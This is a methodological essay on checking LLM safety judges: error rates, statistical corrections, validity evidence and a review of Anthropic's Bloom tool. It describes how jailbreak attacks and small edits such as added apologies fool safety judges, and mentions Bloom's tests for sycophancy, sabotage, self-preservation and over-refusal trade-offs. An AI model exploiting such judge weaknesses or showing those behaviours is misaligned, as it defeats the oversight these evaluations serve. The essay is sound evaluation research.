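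| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Other responses flagged, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 57% |
| Specificity | 85% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Judge B has higher accuracy and kappa than judge A, although it misses 36 violations and judge A misses 20. A judge that passed everything would be more accurate than either, at 92%.

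Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It equals 0.61 for judge A and 0.49 for judge B. J is the fraction of the true difference in violation rates between two target models that remains in the judge's results. If one model violates the policy in 5% of responses and another in 15%, the measured gap will be about 6.1 points with judge A and 4.9 with judge B.

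They conclude that judge A is better, but its extra false alarms also add noise. The gap between these two models would be about equally easy to distinguish from noise with either judge. When selecting responses for human review, the choice of judge depends on how much worse a missed violation is than a false alarm.

### Clinicians and simulated conversations

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) followed most of this procedure in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* to check the judge in VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of how chatbots respond to users who may be at risk of suicide. Three language models each played ten invented users in conversations with each of three chatbots, producing 90 conversations. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had taken part.

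The clinicians filled in a form with 30 items about specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot gave the user a crisis line. The items produce five ratings: whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. Each rating is "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant", and the worst item determines the rating. The judge used the same items and instructions.

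Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians (interval 0.71 to 0.82) and 0.81 between GPT-4o as the judge and the clinicians' majority rating (interval 0.75 to 0.87). For the three other judges, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.82.

This doesn't show that the judge was better than a clinician. The majority rating from three people usually contains less random error than one person's ratings, so it is easier to agree with. When Bentley and colleagues added the judge to the clinicians as another rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone.

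Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest agreement with the human labels (alpha 0.82), but it missed more of the serious failures than GPT-5.2 (alpha 0.78). The majority rating was "high potential for harm" in 106 of 450 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 82 of these (77%), and GPT-5.2 caught 90 (85%).

Most of the evidence concerns common failures. Of the clinicians' 322 ratings of "high potential for harm", 144 were for not checking whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. Only 10 were for sharing information about suicide methods, so the study can't show how reliably the judge would catch that.

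Pooling the five ratings probably raises alpha too. Over half of the clinicians' ratings for asking about risk recorded a serious failure, but fewer than 2% of their ratings for noticing risk did. Two raters who knew only these averages would agree more often than the chance level used in the pooled calculation.

Spring Health, a mental health company, built VERA-MH and paid for the study. It employs all the authors and clinicians, and the authors also hold shares in it. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians from one organisation may agree with each other more than a mixed group would. They also note that the results apply to an earlier version of the evaluation, whose simulated users communicated in a way the clinicians found only somewhat realistic. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the framework, cites the results as a reason to trust the judge.

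The clinicians agreed with one another far more than the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues did, partly because the VERA-MH rubric settles some of the questions on which the psychiatrists differed. For example, the rubric counts failing to remind users that they are talking to an AI as suboptimal, so even a clinician who thinks the reminder is unnecessary has to mark its absence down. High agreement shows that the clinicians could apply this rule, but they might not all have chosen it.

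*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Zeneli and colleagues, 2026) also used narrow questions. Two people answered seven yes/no questions about each of 64 responses to messages from simulated users with psychosis. The kappa between them was 0.80, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. Three judge models had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 against the resulting labels, and their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74.

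The majority vote's kappa was 0.97 on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished a delusion. The second question matters because it covers responses like that of one model, which told a user who feared hostile forces to consider creating a protective barrier.

The study used only 16 different user messages. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the questions, but neither labeller had clinical training, so the kappas measure agreement with careful lay readers.

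### Outputs from adversarial tests

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found much worse performance. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and used five methods to get four open models to comply, from simply asking to automated attacks that make thousands of attempts. People labelled 6,642 of the responses from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four judge models built to detect harmful content.

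To compare attacks and target models, the researchers used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy varied with the attack, the target model and the topic. On responses to direct requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for one target model and 58% for another.

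Neither changing the cutoff nor averaging the judges' scores solved the problem. When three judges were all wrong about a response, the fourth was usually wrong too, with accuracies such as 17%, 23% and 30%.

People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The study therefore can't estimate how many harmful responses that judge missed, or any judge's sensitivity over all the responses. The screening also removed most plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge.

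Suppose a judge correctly labels 9,000 plain refusals but has a sensitivity and specificity of only 55% on 1,000 less obvious responses, half of them harmful. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%, but it misses 45% of the harmful responses, and 45% of its flags are wrong. This judge could look excellent in an ordinary validation study even though it does little better than chance on the less obvious responses.

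The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the total of 6,642, so the percentages or the counts appear to be swapped. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that higher scores were progressively rarer. In that case, people considered only about a fifth of the flagged responses harmful.

False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts and count as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, an attack that produces 1,000 harmless responses has a 63% chance of being counted as successful.

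In one comparison, an attack that relied on repeated sampling had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The researchers corrected the success rate by multiplying it by the share of the judge's flags that were correct. This removes false alarms but doesn't account for harm the judge missed.

### Why the results differ

The conversations in VERA-MH were ordinary dialogue, while attacks can produce distorted text unlike anything in a judge's training. VERA-MH also used general-purpose models with detailed instructions as judges, whereas the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were specialised detectors, one of them based on Llama 2, a 2023 model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore can't show how well a current leading model would judge the same outputs.

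Some of the apparent errors may come from different definitions of harm. The clinicians and the VERA-MH judge used the same form. But in the adversarial study, the labellers counted willing compliance as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, and the specialised judges may have used other definitions.

The researchers also checked the human labels less thoroughly. They reviewed 90 of the labels from outside workers and agreed with 95% of those labels on whether the response was harmful, but the paper gives no agreement figure for the whole set.

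Agreement also varied within VERA-MH. Alpha between the GPT-4o judge and the clinicians' majority was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o but 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. This gap may be partly because the clinicians also agreed with each other most on the GPT-4o conversations. A judge validated on one target model, attack or topic therefore needs another check on new material. The check can be fairly small. With 30 harmful responses of the new kind, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 should catch about 27, and one whose sensitivity has fallen to 0.60 about 18.

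### Correcting the headline rate

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can use them to correct the share of responses it flags. The flagged share combines the harm that the judge catches with its false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

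corrected rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 30% of responses and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. The corrected rate of harmful responses is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. Of every 1,000 responses, 200 are harmful, and the judge flags 180 of those and 120 of the 800 harmless ones.

The error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance of the corrected rate as

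(A + B + C) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

where

- A = flagged share × (1 − flagged share) / number of responses the judge scored
- B = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of harmless labelled responses
- C = true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of harmful labelled responses

Suppose the judge scored 1,000 responses, and people labelled 200 others, 160 as harmless and 40 as harmful. A is then 0.00021, B is 0.00051 and C is 0.00009. Their sum divided by 0.75² is 0.00144, so the standard error is 0.038 and the 95% interval is 20% plus or minus 7.4 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating specificity, because most responses are harmless. With unlimited judge scores, the interval would narrow only to plus or minus 6.4 points.

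The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of error of plus or minus 5.5 points, which is smaller than the corrected judge's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives when this happens. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true rate is 20%, both must exceed about 0.89 for the corrected rate to be more precise than the labels alone, even with unlimited judge scores. At a true rate of 5%, the threshold rises to 0.96. In a test on people's preferences between chatbot answers, none of seven judges was accurate enough.

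### Combining a few labels with many judge scores

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, makes better use of both sources. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

estimate = harmful share among labelled responses + λ × (judge's flagged share on the other responses − its flagged share on the labelled ones)

Suppose people find harm in 22% of the 200 labelled responses, and the judge flags 33% of the same 200 but only 30% of the other 1,000. The labelled sample probably overrepresents harm slightly. With λ at 0.48, the estimate is 22% − 0.48 × (33% − 30%), or about 20.6%.

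A later version of the method, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ falls to about zero and only the human labels count. The table compares the methods for a true rate of 20%:

| Method | Expected result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags, uncorrected | 30% | ±2.8 points |
| Judge's flags, corrected by the formula | 20% | ±7.4 points |
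| 200 human labels alone | 20% | ±5.5 points |
| Labels and judge combined | 20% | ±4.4 points |

Combining the two gives the precision of about 310 human labels rather than 200. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than the 1978 formula, in simulations with label sets as small as 20. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to ranking models when earlier results determine which pair of them people compare next.

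One advantage of the older formula is that it works with labels from a set with a different rate of harm from the responses being scored, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Prediction-powered inference needs labels for responses like the ones being scored, with the same rate of harm.

The judge's error rates often change on new material. Suppose its specificity falls from 0.85 to 0.75 on a new attack, while its sensitivity stays at 0.90 and the true rate of harmful responses stays at 20%. The judge will then flag 38% of responses, and correcting with the old error rates will give an estimate of 31%. The attack will seem to have made the model more harmful, even though only the judge's specificity has changed.

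Fiedler found a more extreme case with two language models' answers to biology questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge was much worse at grading its answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for the other model. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put the first model 33 points behind, and the interval excluded zero. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, put it 15 points ahead, which got the direction right but overstated the gap. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and treating all the estimates with caution when J is low or differs between models.

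None of these methods works well when harm is rare. If 1% of responses are harmful, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 will flag about 158 of 1,000 responses, and only 9 of those will be harmful. With 200 randomly chosen labels, the corrected rate is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, and combining the labels with the judge's scores hardly improves on using the labels alone.

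A better plan would be for people to label all 158 flagged responses and use the remaining 42 labels on a random sample of the 842 that the judge passed. This would remove the false alarms but set only a loose limit on how many harmful responses the judge missed. Even if none of the 42 were harmful, the upper limit at 95% confidence would be 7% of the passed responses, or about 58.

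## Gathering evidence that the score measures safety

Suppose a judge flags 20 of model A's responses to 500 harmful requests and 45 of model B's, and experts who read a sample agree with nearly every verdict. The evaluator then reports that model A is less likely than model B to help with serious harm. The experts read only responses to the evaluator's own prompts, but this claim also covers requests the evaluator didn't write and conversations that haven't happened yet.

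### Breaking the claim into steps

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as evaluating an argument. The evaluator writes out every inference that leads from the scores to the claim, then looks for evidence for or against each one. The claim about models A and B depends on the first three inferences in this table, and a decision to release model A also depends on the fourth.

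| Inference | What it assumes | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| From rating to response | The ratings reflect harm, equally well for both models | Human labels for both models, edits to the responses' style |
| From these responses to the domain of prompts | The prompts represent the requests the claim covers | Expert review of coverage, an error bar on the difference |
| From the domain to behaviour in use | Real conversations resemble the test | Samples of real conversations, longer tests |
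| From behaviour to a decision | Acting on the difference does more good than harm | Severity of the failures, monitoring after release |

An argument like this is only as strong as its weakest step. If the prompts are a random sample, the gap between the models is 5 percentage points, give or take 3, which is decent evidence for the second inference but no evidence for the third. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Labelling another thousand responses wouldn't help an evaluator whose single-message prompts look nothing like the conversations in which people get dangerous help.

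The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, by AERA, APA and NCME, list five kinds of validity evidence: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. The 2014 edition is still current. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the committee revising it, which was still asking for comments at an AERA and NCME session in 2026.

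### Which harms the prompts cover

Evidence about content starts with a definition of the harm, and many benchmarks lack a settled one. Bean and colleagues found that 78% of benchmarks defined what they measured, but 48% of those definitions were contested. They give harmlessness as an example. About 12% of the benchmarks used material chosen purely because it was easy to get, and another 27% did so in part. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52).

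*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out part of what it should measure. The omissions can be large. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the EU AI Act's list of model capabilities. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The count probably misses tests in which a model acts in a simulated environment, but anyone who assembles a safety test from existing questions could easily leave out the same topics.

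To test coverage, the evaluator can ask several experts to list the serious harms, with weights, before they see any prompts. The experts then assign each prompt to a harm on their list, and any harm without prompts is a gap. They can also say whether each prompt is essential. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe's content validity ratio summarises their answers:

content validity ratio = (number who say essential − half the experts) / half the experts

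If 8 of 10 experts call a prompt essential, the ratio is (8 − 5) / 5, or 0.6. The ratio covers only existing prompts, so it can't replace the list.

The weights can change which model looks safer. Suppose 400 of the 500 prompts concern privacy and 100 concern weapons. Model A fails 2% of the privacy prompts and 12% of the weapons prompts, and model B fails 10% and 5%. Those rates produce the 20 and 45 flagged responses above. If the experts give weapons 60% of the weight, model A's overall failure rate rises to 8% and model B's falls to 7%.

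The experts should read the rubric too. On the 1 to 5 scale from the first section, complete instructions for making itching powder and for making a nerve agent both get a 5, so any claim about serious harm based on this scale also needs a separate measure of severity.

### Edits that change the style but not the harm

Response-process evidence concerns how the judge arrives at a rating. The judge's written explanation is a poor guide to this. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that studies of judges' explanations have checked whether they are coherent or stable, but not whether they reflect what determined the score. Editing the responses is a more direct test. If the evaluator changes something irrelevant to harm, the rating should stay the same.

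Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts on misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child abuse material. The judges picked the safer response in each pair or called a tie.

In one test, the judges compared a response with a copy that opened with an apology and a refusal but then gave the same content, so the right answer was a tie. In a second test, they compared responses from two models after the researchers added the apology to all of one model's responses. The table shows results for five of the judges. The preference for the apologetic copy is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

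| Judge | Votes changed on a rerun | Preference for the apologetic copy | Change in a model's win rate after adding apologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.7% | +97 | +15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.9% | +67 | +10 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.0% | +40 | +5 |
| Command R Plus | 0.7% | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | 1.6% | −49 | −8 |

Rerunning the comparisons would have revealed almost none of this bias. Mixtral 8x7B never changed a vote between runs, yet it strongly preferred the apologetic copies. The bias was smaller in comparisons between different models' responses, presumably because those responses differed in more important ways, but a shift of 10 or 15 points could still reorder many rankings.

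Other edits had less effect. A fake source tended to count against a response, and rewording a response at greater length changed win rates by at most 2 points. The finding on length goes against the common belief that judges reward length for its own sake. Earlier tests often added information when they lengthened responses, whereas Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant kept the meaning the same.

Agreement with human labels ranged from 62% to 71% and didn't reliably predict which judges would be robust to the edits. In each family, the larger model agreed with human labels more than the smaller one but wasn't consistently more robust. A majority vote of three judges, chosen partly for their opposite biases, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate the preference for apologies.

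These judges are all from 2024 or earlier, so the effect sizes may not hold for current ones. The researchers work at Cohere, which makes Command R Plus, the judge that did best.

An evaluator who uses single ratings can run a similar test by making four versions of each of 100 harmful responses: with and without the dangerous details, and with and without an apology. People should confirm that adding the apology leaves the harm unchanged. The mean ratings might come out like this:

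| | No apology | Apology |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous details kept | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Dangerous details removed | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Removing the harmful details lowers the rating by 1.65 points on average, and adding an apology lowers it by 1.35, so the apology affects this judge's rating nearly as much as the harmful details do. Both kinds of edit are necessary, because a judge that gave every response a 3 would pass a test that only added apologies.

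### A reliable judge of apologies

A judge can be almost perfectly reliable, match human labels closely and still rank models in the wrong order. For example, a judge might pass any response containing an apology and flag the rest. The evaluator checks it on 200 labelled responses from an older model, half of them harmful. That model apologised in 95 of the 100 harmless responses and 5 of the 100 harmful ones, so the judge matches the labels 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90.

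The evaluator then scores 1,000 responses from each of two new models. Model C apologises in 90% of its responses, regardless of what follows the apology, and 20% of all its responses are harmful. Model D often refuses without apologising, so only 70% of its responses contain an apology, and 5% are harmful. The judge flags 10% of model C's responses and 30% of model D's. Model D therefore looks three times as harmful as model C, when it is actually a quarter as harmful.

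Regrading doesn't expose the judge's error. If the judge changes its verdict on only 4 of the 2,000 responses, the intraclass correlation is 0.99, even though the judge is mistaking apologies for safety. The human labels didn't expose the error either, because apologies and safety nearly always went together in the older model's responses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant make the same point about any labelled set in which most of the safe responses apologise. You can't tell from agreement with those labels whether the judge has recognised safety or apologies. Labels for responses from models C and D would have exposed the error, as would the apology edit.

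### Changing the rating scale

The numbers on the scale shouldn't matter much either. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this with six judges, which scored the same material from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. With the scores converted to a common range, the average intraclass correlation across the three scales was 0.95 for ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements, but 0.74 for the open-ended answers in MT-Bench. For the weakest judge, Mistral 7B, the figures were 0.97 and 0.48. Changing the scale seems to have little effect on toxicity ratings, but rating how much a half-helpful answer would assist a poisoner is probably closer to rating MT-Bench answers.

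Some of this inconsistency is random variation from sampling, because the judges ran at a temperature of 1. An evaluator who repeats the experiment should therefore grade each response more than once on each scale, and compare the disagreement between scales with the disagreement between repeated grades on the same scale.

The researchers also compared the judges' average scores with those of 12 graduate students on 150 items. Agreement was 0.85 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.81 on 0 to 10 and 0.84 on 0 to 100. This is weak evidence for preferring 0 to 5, since agreement was only 0.01 higher than on 0 to 100, and agreement on MT-Bench was highest on the 0 to 10 scale.

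The differences between tasks were far larger. On the 0 to 5 scale, agreement with the students was 0.86 for ToxiGen and 0.52 for MT-Bench. A pooled figure can hide such differences, an effect the paper calls a "reliability illusion". The average of the six judges had a reliability of 0.94 over all the material but only 0.57 on summaries. An evaluator who pools easy refusals with difficult partial answers should therefore also report the two groups separately.

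### Whether one score is enough

Internal structure can only be tested across a set of prompts, because a single rating has none. If the evaluator reports one safety score per model, that score should be about as good as separate scores for each type of harm at predicting which prompts the model fails. Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench's total score failed a test of this kind.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a similar test on pairs of benchmarks, using results from 53 models. They predicted hidden results from either a single ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure.

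Separate scores improved the AUC by 0.012 for pairs of benchmarks that measured the same capability, and by 0.032 for pairs that measured the same safety concept. So two benchmarks that share a safety label tend to have less in common than two that share a capability label. This is a fault if the parts are meant to reflect one trait, but not if they are meant to form an index. In both cases, it is harder to identify a model's weak spots from its total score.

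This test needs every model's result on every prompt, but developers often publish only averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that the lack of prompt-level results hinders validity research.

The same data can reveal prompts that work differently for different groups of models, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the usual method, which compares models with similar total scores. Suppose one developer's models fail a particular prompt 40% of the time, while other models with the same overall failure rate fail it 10% of the time. The odds of failure are six times as high for that developer's models. They may have a real weakness, or the judge may be misreading their style, and someone has to read the responses to find out which.

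A bias that affects every prompt escapes this check, because it distorts the totals used for matching as well.

### Correlations with other measures

A safety score should correlate more strongly with other measures of safety than with measures of anything else. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed testing this by measuring several traits with several methods, a design called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, even if those share a method. If a judge's harm ratings correlate at 0.8 with its own politeness ratings but at only 0.4 with people's harm ratings, the ratings depend more on the method than on the trait.

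Desai and colleagues adapted this design to compare how 56 benchmarks rank models, leaving out eight with formatting problems or little spread. Rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated weakly. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a language-model judge predicted similar rankings much better than sharing a concept did. This finding needs caution because refusal benchmarks with free-text answers use judges, so sharing a judge partly overlaps with sharing a concept.

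Some benchmarks seem to measure the wrong thing. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions that can't be answered from the text, such as whether the man or the woman at a gym is strong. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (interval 0.07 to 0.23).

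A safety score can be valid and still correlate with capability, since a more capable model may be better at noticing a disguised harmful request. Comparing models of similar capability shows whether the score measures anything beyond capability.

Within one evaluation, the obvious rivals to harm are length and refusal wording. Some correlation with refusal wording is legitimate because refusals usually are safer. The evaluator can allow for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly the judge's rating (J) and the wording (W) are related among responses that experts (E) consider equally harmful:

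partial correlation = (r_JW − r_JE × r_WE) / √((1 − r_JE²) × (1 − r_WE²))

Here are two invented judges. The experts' ratings correlate with the presence of an apology at −0.50.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with experts' ratings | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with apologies | −0.45 | −0.80 |
| Correlation with apologies, allowing for experts' ratings | −0.10 | −0.73 |

Judge X gives lower ratings to apologetic responses mostly because they are less harmful, whereas Judge Y would give them lower ratings even if they were as harmful as other responses. Random errors in the experts' ratings can leave a small partial correlation even for a good judge, so a value of −0.10 is not concerning.

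Scores should also separate groups of models that are known to differ, such as a model and a copy with its refusals removed, or ordinary models and ones that researchers have trained to misbehave. A judge needs to pass this test, but passing shows little, because the differences are usually large and even the apology-counting judge would pass. A harder test uses one model under two sets of instructions, one to apologise and then answer in full, and the other to refuse without apologising. Only a judge that scores content rather than wording will rate the responses under the first set as more harmful.

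### What happens when people act on the score

Once developers choose between versions of a model by its score, they select for whatever improves that score. Suppose the judge's mean harm rating falls from 2.5 to 1.5 over a year, while experts' ratings of a sample fall only from 2.4 to 2.3. Most of the fall in the judge's rating then comes from changes that experts don't rate as less harmful. To detect this, the evaluator needs new human labels at each release, from people who aren't involved in training the model.

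The score can also push developers towards models that refuse too much, given the trade-off already seen between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard. Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off in a wider set of benchmarks. An evaluator who picks the model with the fewest flagged responses should therefore also test it on harmless questions, such as which foods are dangerous for dogs.

Unwanted refusals count against the validity of a harm score if the evaluator presents it as a measure of how well the model handles risky topics overall. If the evaluator claims only that the model gives less harmful help, the refusals are a drawback of the decision but don't make the score invalid.

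### Whether judges came into use too early

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted language-model judges before they had good evidence of the judges' validity. Their position paper questions the assumptions that judges can stand in for people, evaluate capably, scale well and cost little.

The evidence for the first assumption is mainly correlation with human ratings, so it depends on the quality of those ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues show how three papers used SummEval, a set of summaries that people had rated for qualities such as fluency. The human raters had a definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 5. In one paper the judge had no definition, in another it had a new one, and in the third it had the original with "disfluency", a term for speech problems, added as the lowest level. The scales varied too. Even if the judges' scores correlated highly with the human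 ratings, it would be unclear what both were measuring.

The paper cites an experiment in which small changes to harmful outputs led safety judges to pass as many as 100% of them as safe. It also warns that developers use judges at scale to produce training data, guide training and test the result, so a model may learn to satisfy the same kind of judge that later scores it. The price of a grading does not account for the energy it uses or the income that human annotators lose.

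One reply is that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, so nobody needs to settle whether judges in general are valid. An evaluator can validate one judge with one rubric for one purpose, as Bentley and colleagues began to do for conversations about suicide. Chehbouni and colleagues accept much of this. They write that researchers need to assess judges in context, and that well-implemented judges could spare people from reading traumatic material.

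The reply answers a blanket rejection of judges, but each evaluator still has to show that their scores measure what they are meant to, and many don't. Bean and colleagues found that only 53% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and some of those papers only argued for their design. The reply also doesn't address the concerns about energy and lost work.

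Even when each use is validated separately, some evidence can be reused. If the evaluator switches to a new judge but the claim stays the same, the experts' review of the prompts still applies. The evaluator can also reuse the human labels, because they describe the responses, but has to compare them with the new judge's ratings and repeat the style-edit test. With 100 responses in four versions each, that test takes 400 gradings.

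## Judging a published evaluation, with Anthropic's Bloom as the example

Most people who rely on a safety score didn't help produce it and can't regrade the responses or collect labels. They have to work out from the published report what the developers checked and which claims the results support. Bloom, an open-source evaluation tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, is a good example because its developers published more evidence about their judge than most do.

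### What Bloom measures

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written description of a behaviour, such as going along with a user's delusions. A language model studies the description and invents scenarios meant to elicit the behaviour. It then plays the user and simulates any software tools in a conversation with the target model. A judge reads the conversation and scores how strongly the behaviour is present, from 1 to 10. The headline figure, the elicitation rate, is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

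The launch results cover 16 models and four behaviours: sycophancy towards delusions, sabotage, self-preservation, and favouring oneself when asked to judge neutrally. Each model had 100 conversations per behaviour, and the researchers ran the whole set three times. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, played the user and judged the conversations. In the charts in Anthropic's summary, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0% for both sycophancy and sabotage, and DeepSeek V3 scores between 70% and 91% on most behaviours.

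The scenarios are designed to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. The sabotage test is even further from ordinary use because the target's instructions tell it to carry out the sabotage. A high rate on that test means the model was able and willing to follow those instructions, and Gupta and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't measuring the model's own inclination to sabotage.

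### The repeated gradings

The researchers measured decoding noise by having judges score each of 50 conversations five times. The Claude models' scores almost never changed, and Claude Sonnet 4's were particularly consistent. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially without extended reasoning.

The experiment was well designed. Each request contained something unique, so no cache could return a stored reply. Stored replies had spoiled Anand's repeats. The results plot standard deviations against each conversation's average score, which is more useful than a single coefficient because it shows where on the scale the noise is. GPT-5's noise grew with the average score, so it was greatest in the conversations that determine the elicitation rate.

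So a reader can be fairly confident that Opus 4.1 would give nearly the same scores again, but consistent scores aren't necessarily correct. In Bloom's data, Sonnet 4 was the most consistent judge, but at least three other Claude models agreed better with the human labels.

### Forty conversations with human labels

The researchers scored 40 conversations by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75, GPT-5 0.47 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B 0.23.

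Forty is a small number. The usual way to put an interval around a correlation r is to convert it to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3). For 0.86 and 40 independent conversations, z is 1.29 and its standard error is 0.16. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives an interval from about 0.75 to 0.92. (A correction for rank correlations widens it slightly, to between 0.72 and 0.93.) Opus 4.1 clearly tracks the human scores, then, but the data can't distinguish a good judge from an excellent one.

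The correlation of 0.86 is probably somewhat too high, because it is the highest of 11 judges' results on the same conversations. If all 11 judges had a true correlation of 0.80 and independent sampling errors, the highest observed correlation would average about 0.88. The actual judges' results differed by far more than sampling error alone could explain, so the inflation is likely to be smaller than in this example. Testing Opus 4.1 alone against a fresh set of labels would settle whether 0.86 is too high.

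The judge's instructions also favour the Claude models. Gupta and colleagues revised them repeatedly after reading conversations that the judge had scored badly, and they acknowledge that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 probably did best partly because the revisions addressed those models' failures. They finished the instructions before labelling the 40 conversations, as they should have, but the comparison is still a poor guide to how GPT-5 would do with instructions written around its own mistakes.

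The researchers drew the conversations from across the range of scores, which is sensible for finding errors but raises the correlation. For example, scores might have a standard deviation of 3 in the labelled set but 1.5 in an ordinary test of a well-behaved model. With errors of the same size, a correlation of 0.86 in the labelled set would correspond to about 0.64 in the ordinary test.

The 40 labels are spread over 12 behaviours, so each behaviour has about three or four. That is too few to validate the judge on self-preservation or any other single behaviour, because a judge that scored three conversations at random would put them in the right order one time in six. Getting an interval as narrow as the one above for each behaviour would take about 480 labels in total. The pooled correlation could be high even if the judge failed completely on one behaviour, provided it did well on the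 other 11.

### What the correlation leaves out

A rank correlation can't reveal whether a judge scores everything too high, which would inflate the elicitation rate. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by sorting the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed best on the low and high groups. In the few cases where one gave a low score and the other a high one, they found no systematic error. They argue that the extremes matter most because the elicitation rate uses a cutoff. But the cutoff lies between 6 and 7, so a disagreement between medium and high changes the rate as much as one between low and high.

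Sensitivity and specificity at the cutoff would have been more useful, because a reader could use them to correct the headline rate, but estimates from 40 conversations would have been imprecise. For example, if people had scored 15 of the conversations at 7 or more and the judge had done the same for 14 of those 15, its sensitivity would be 93%, with an interval from 70% to 99%.

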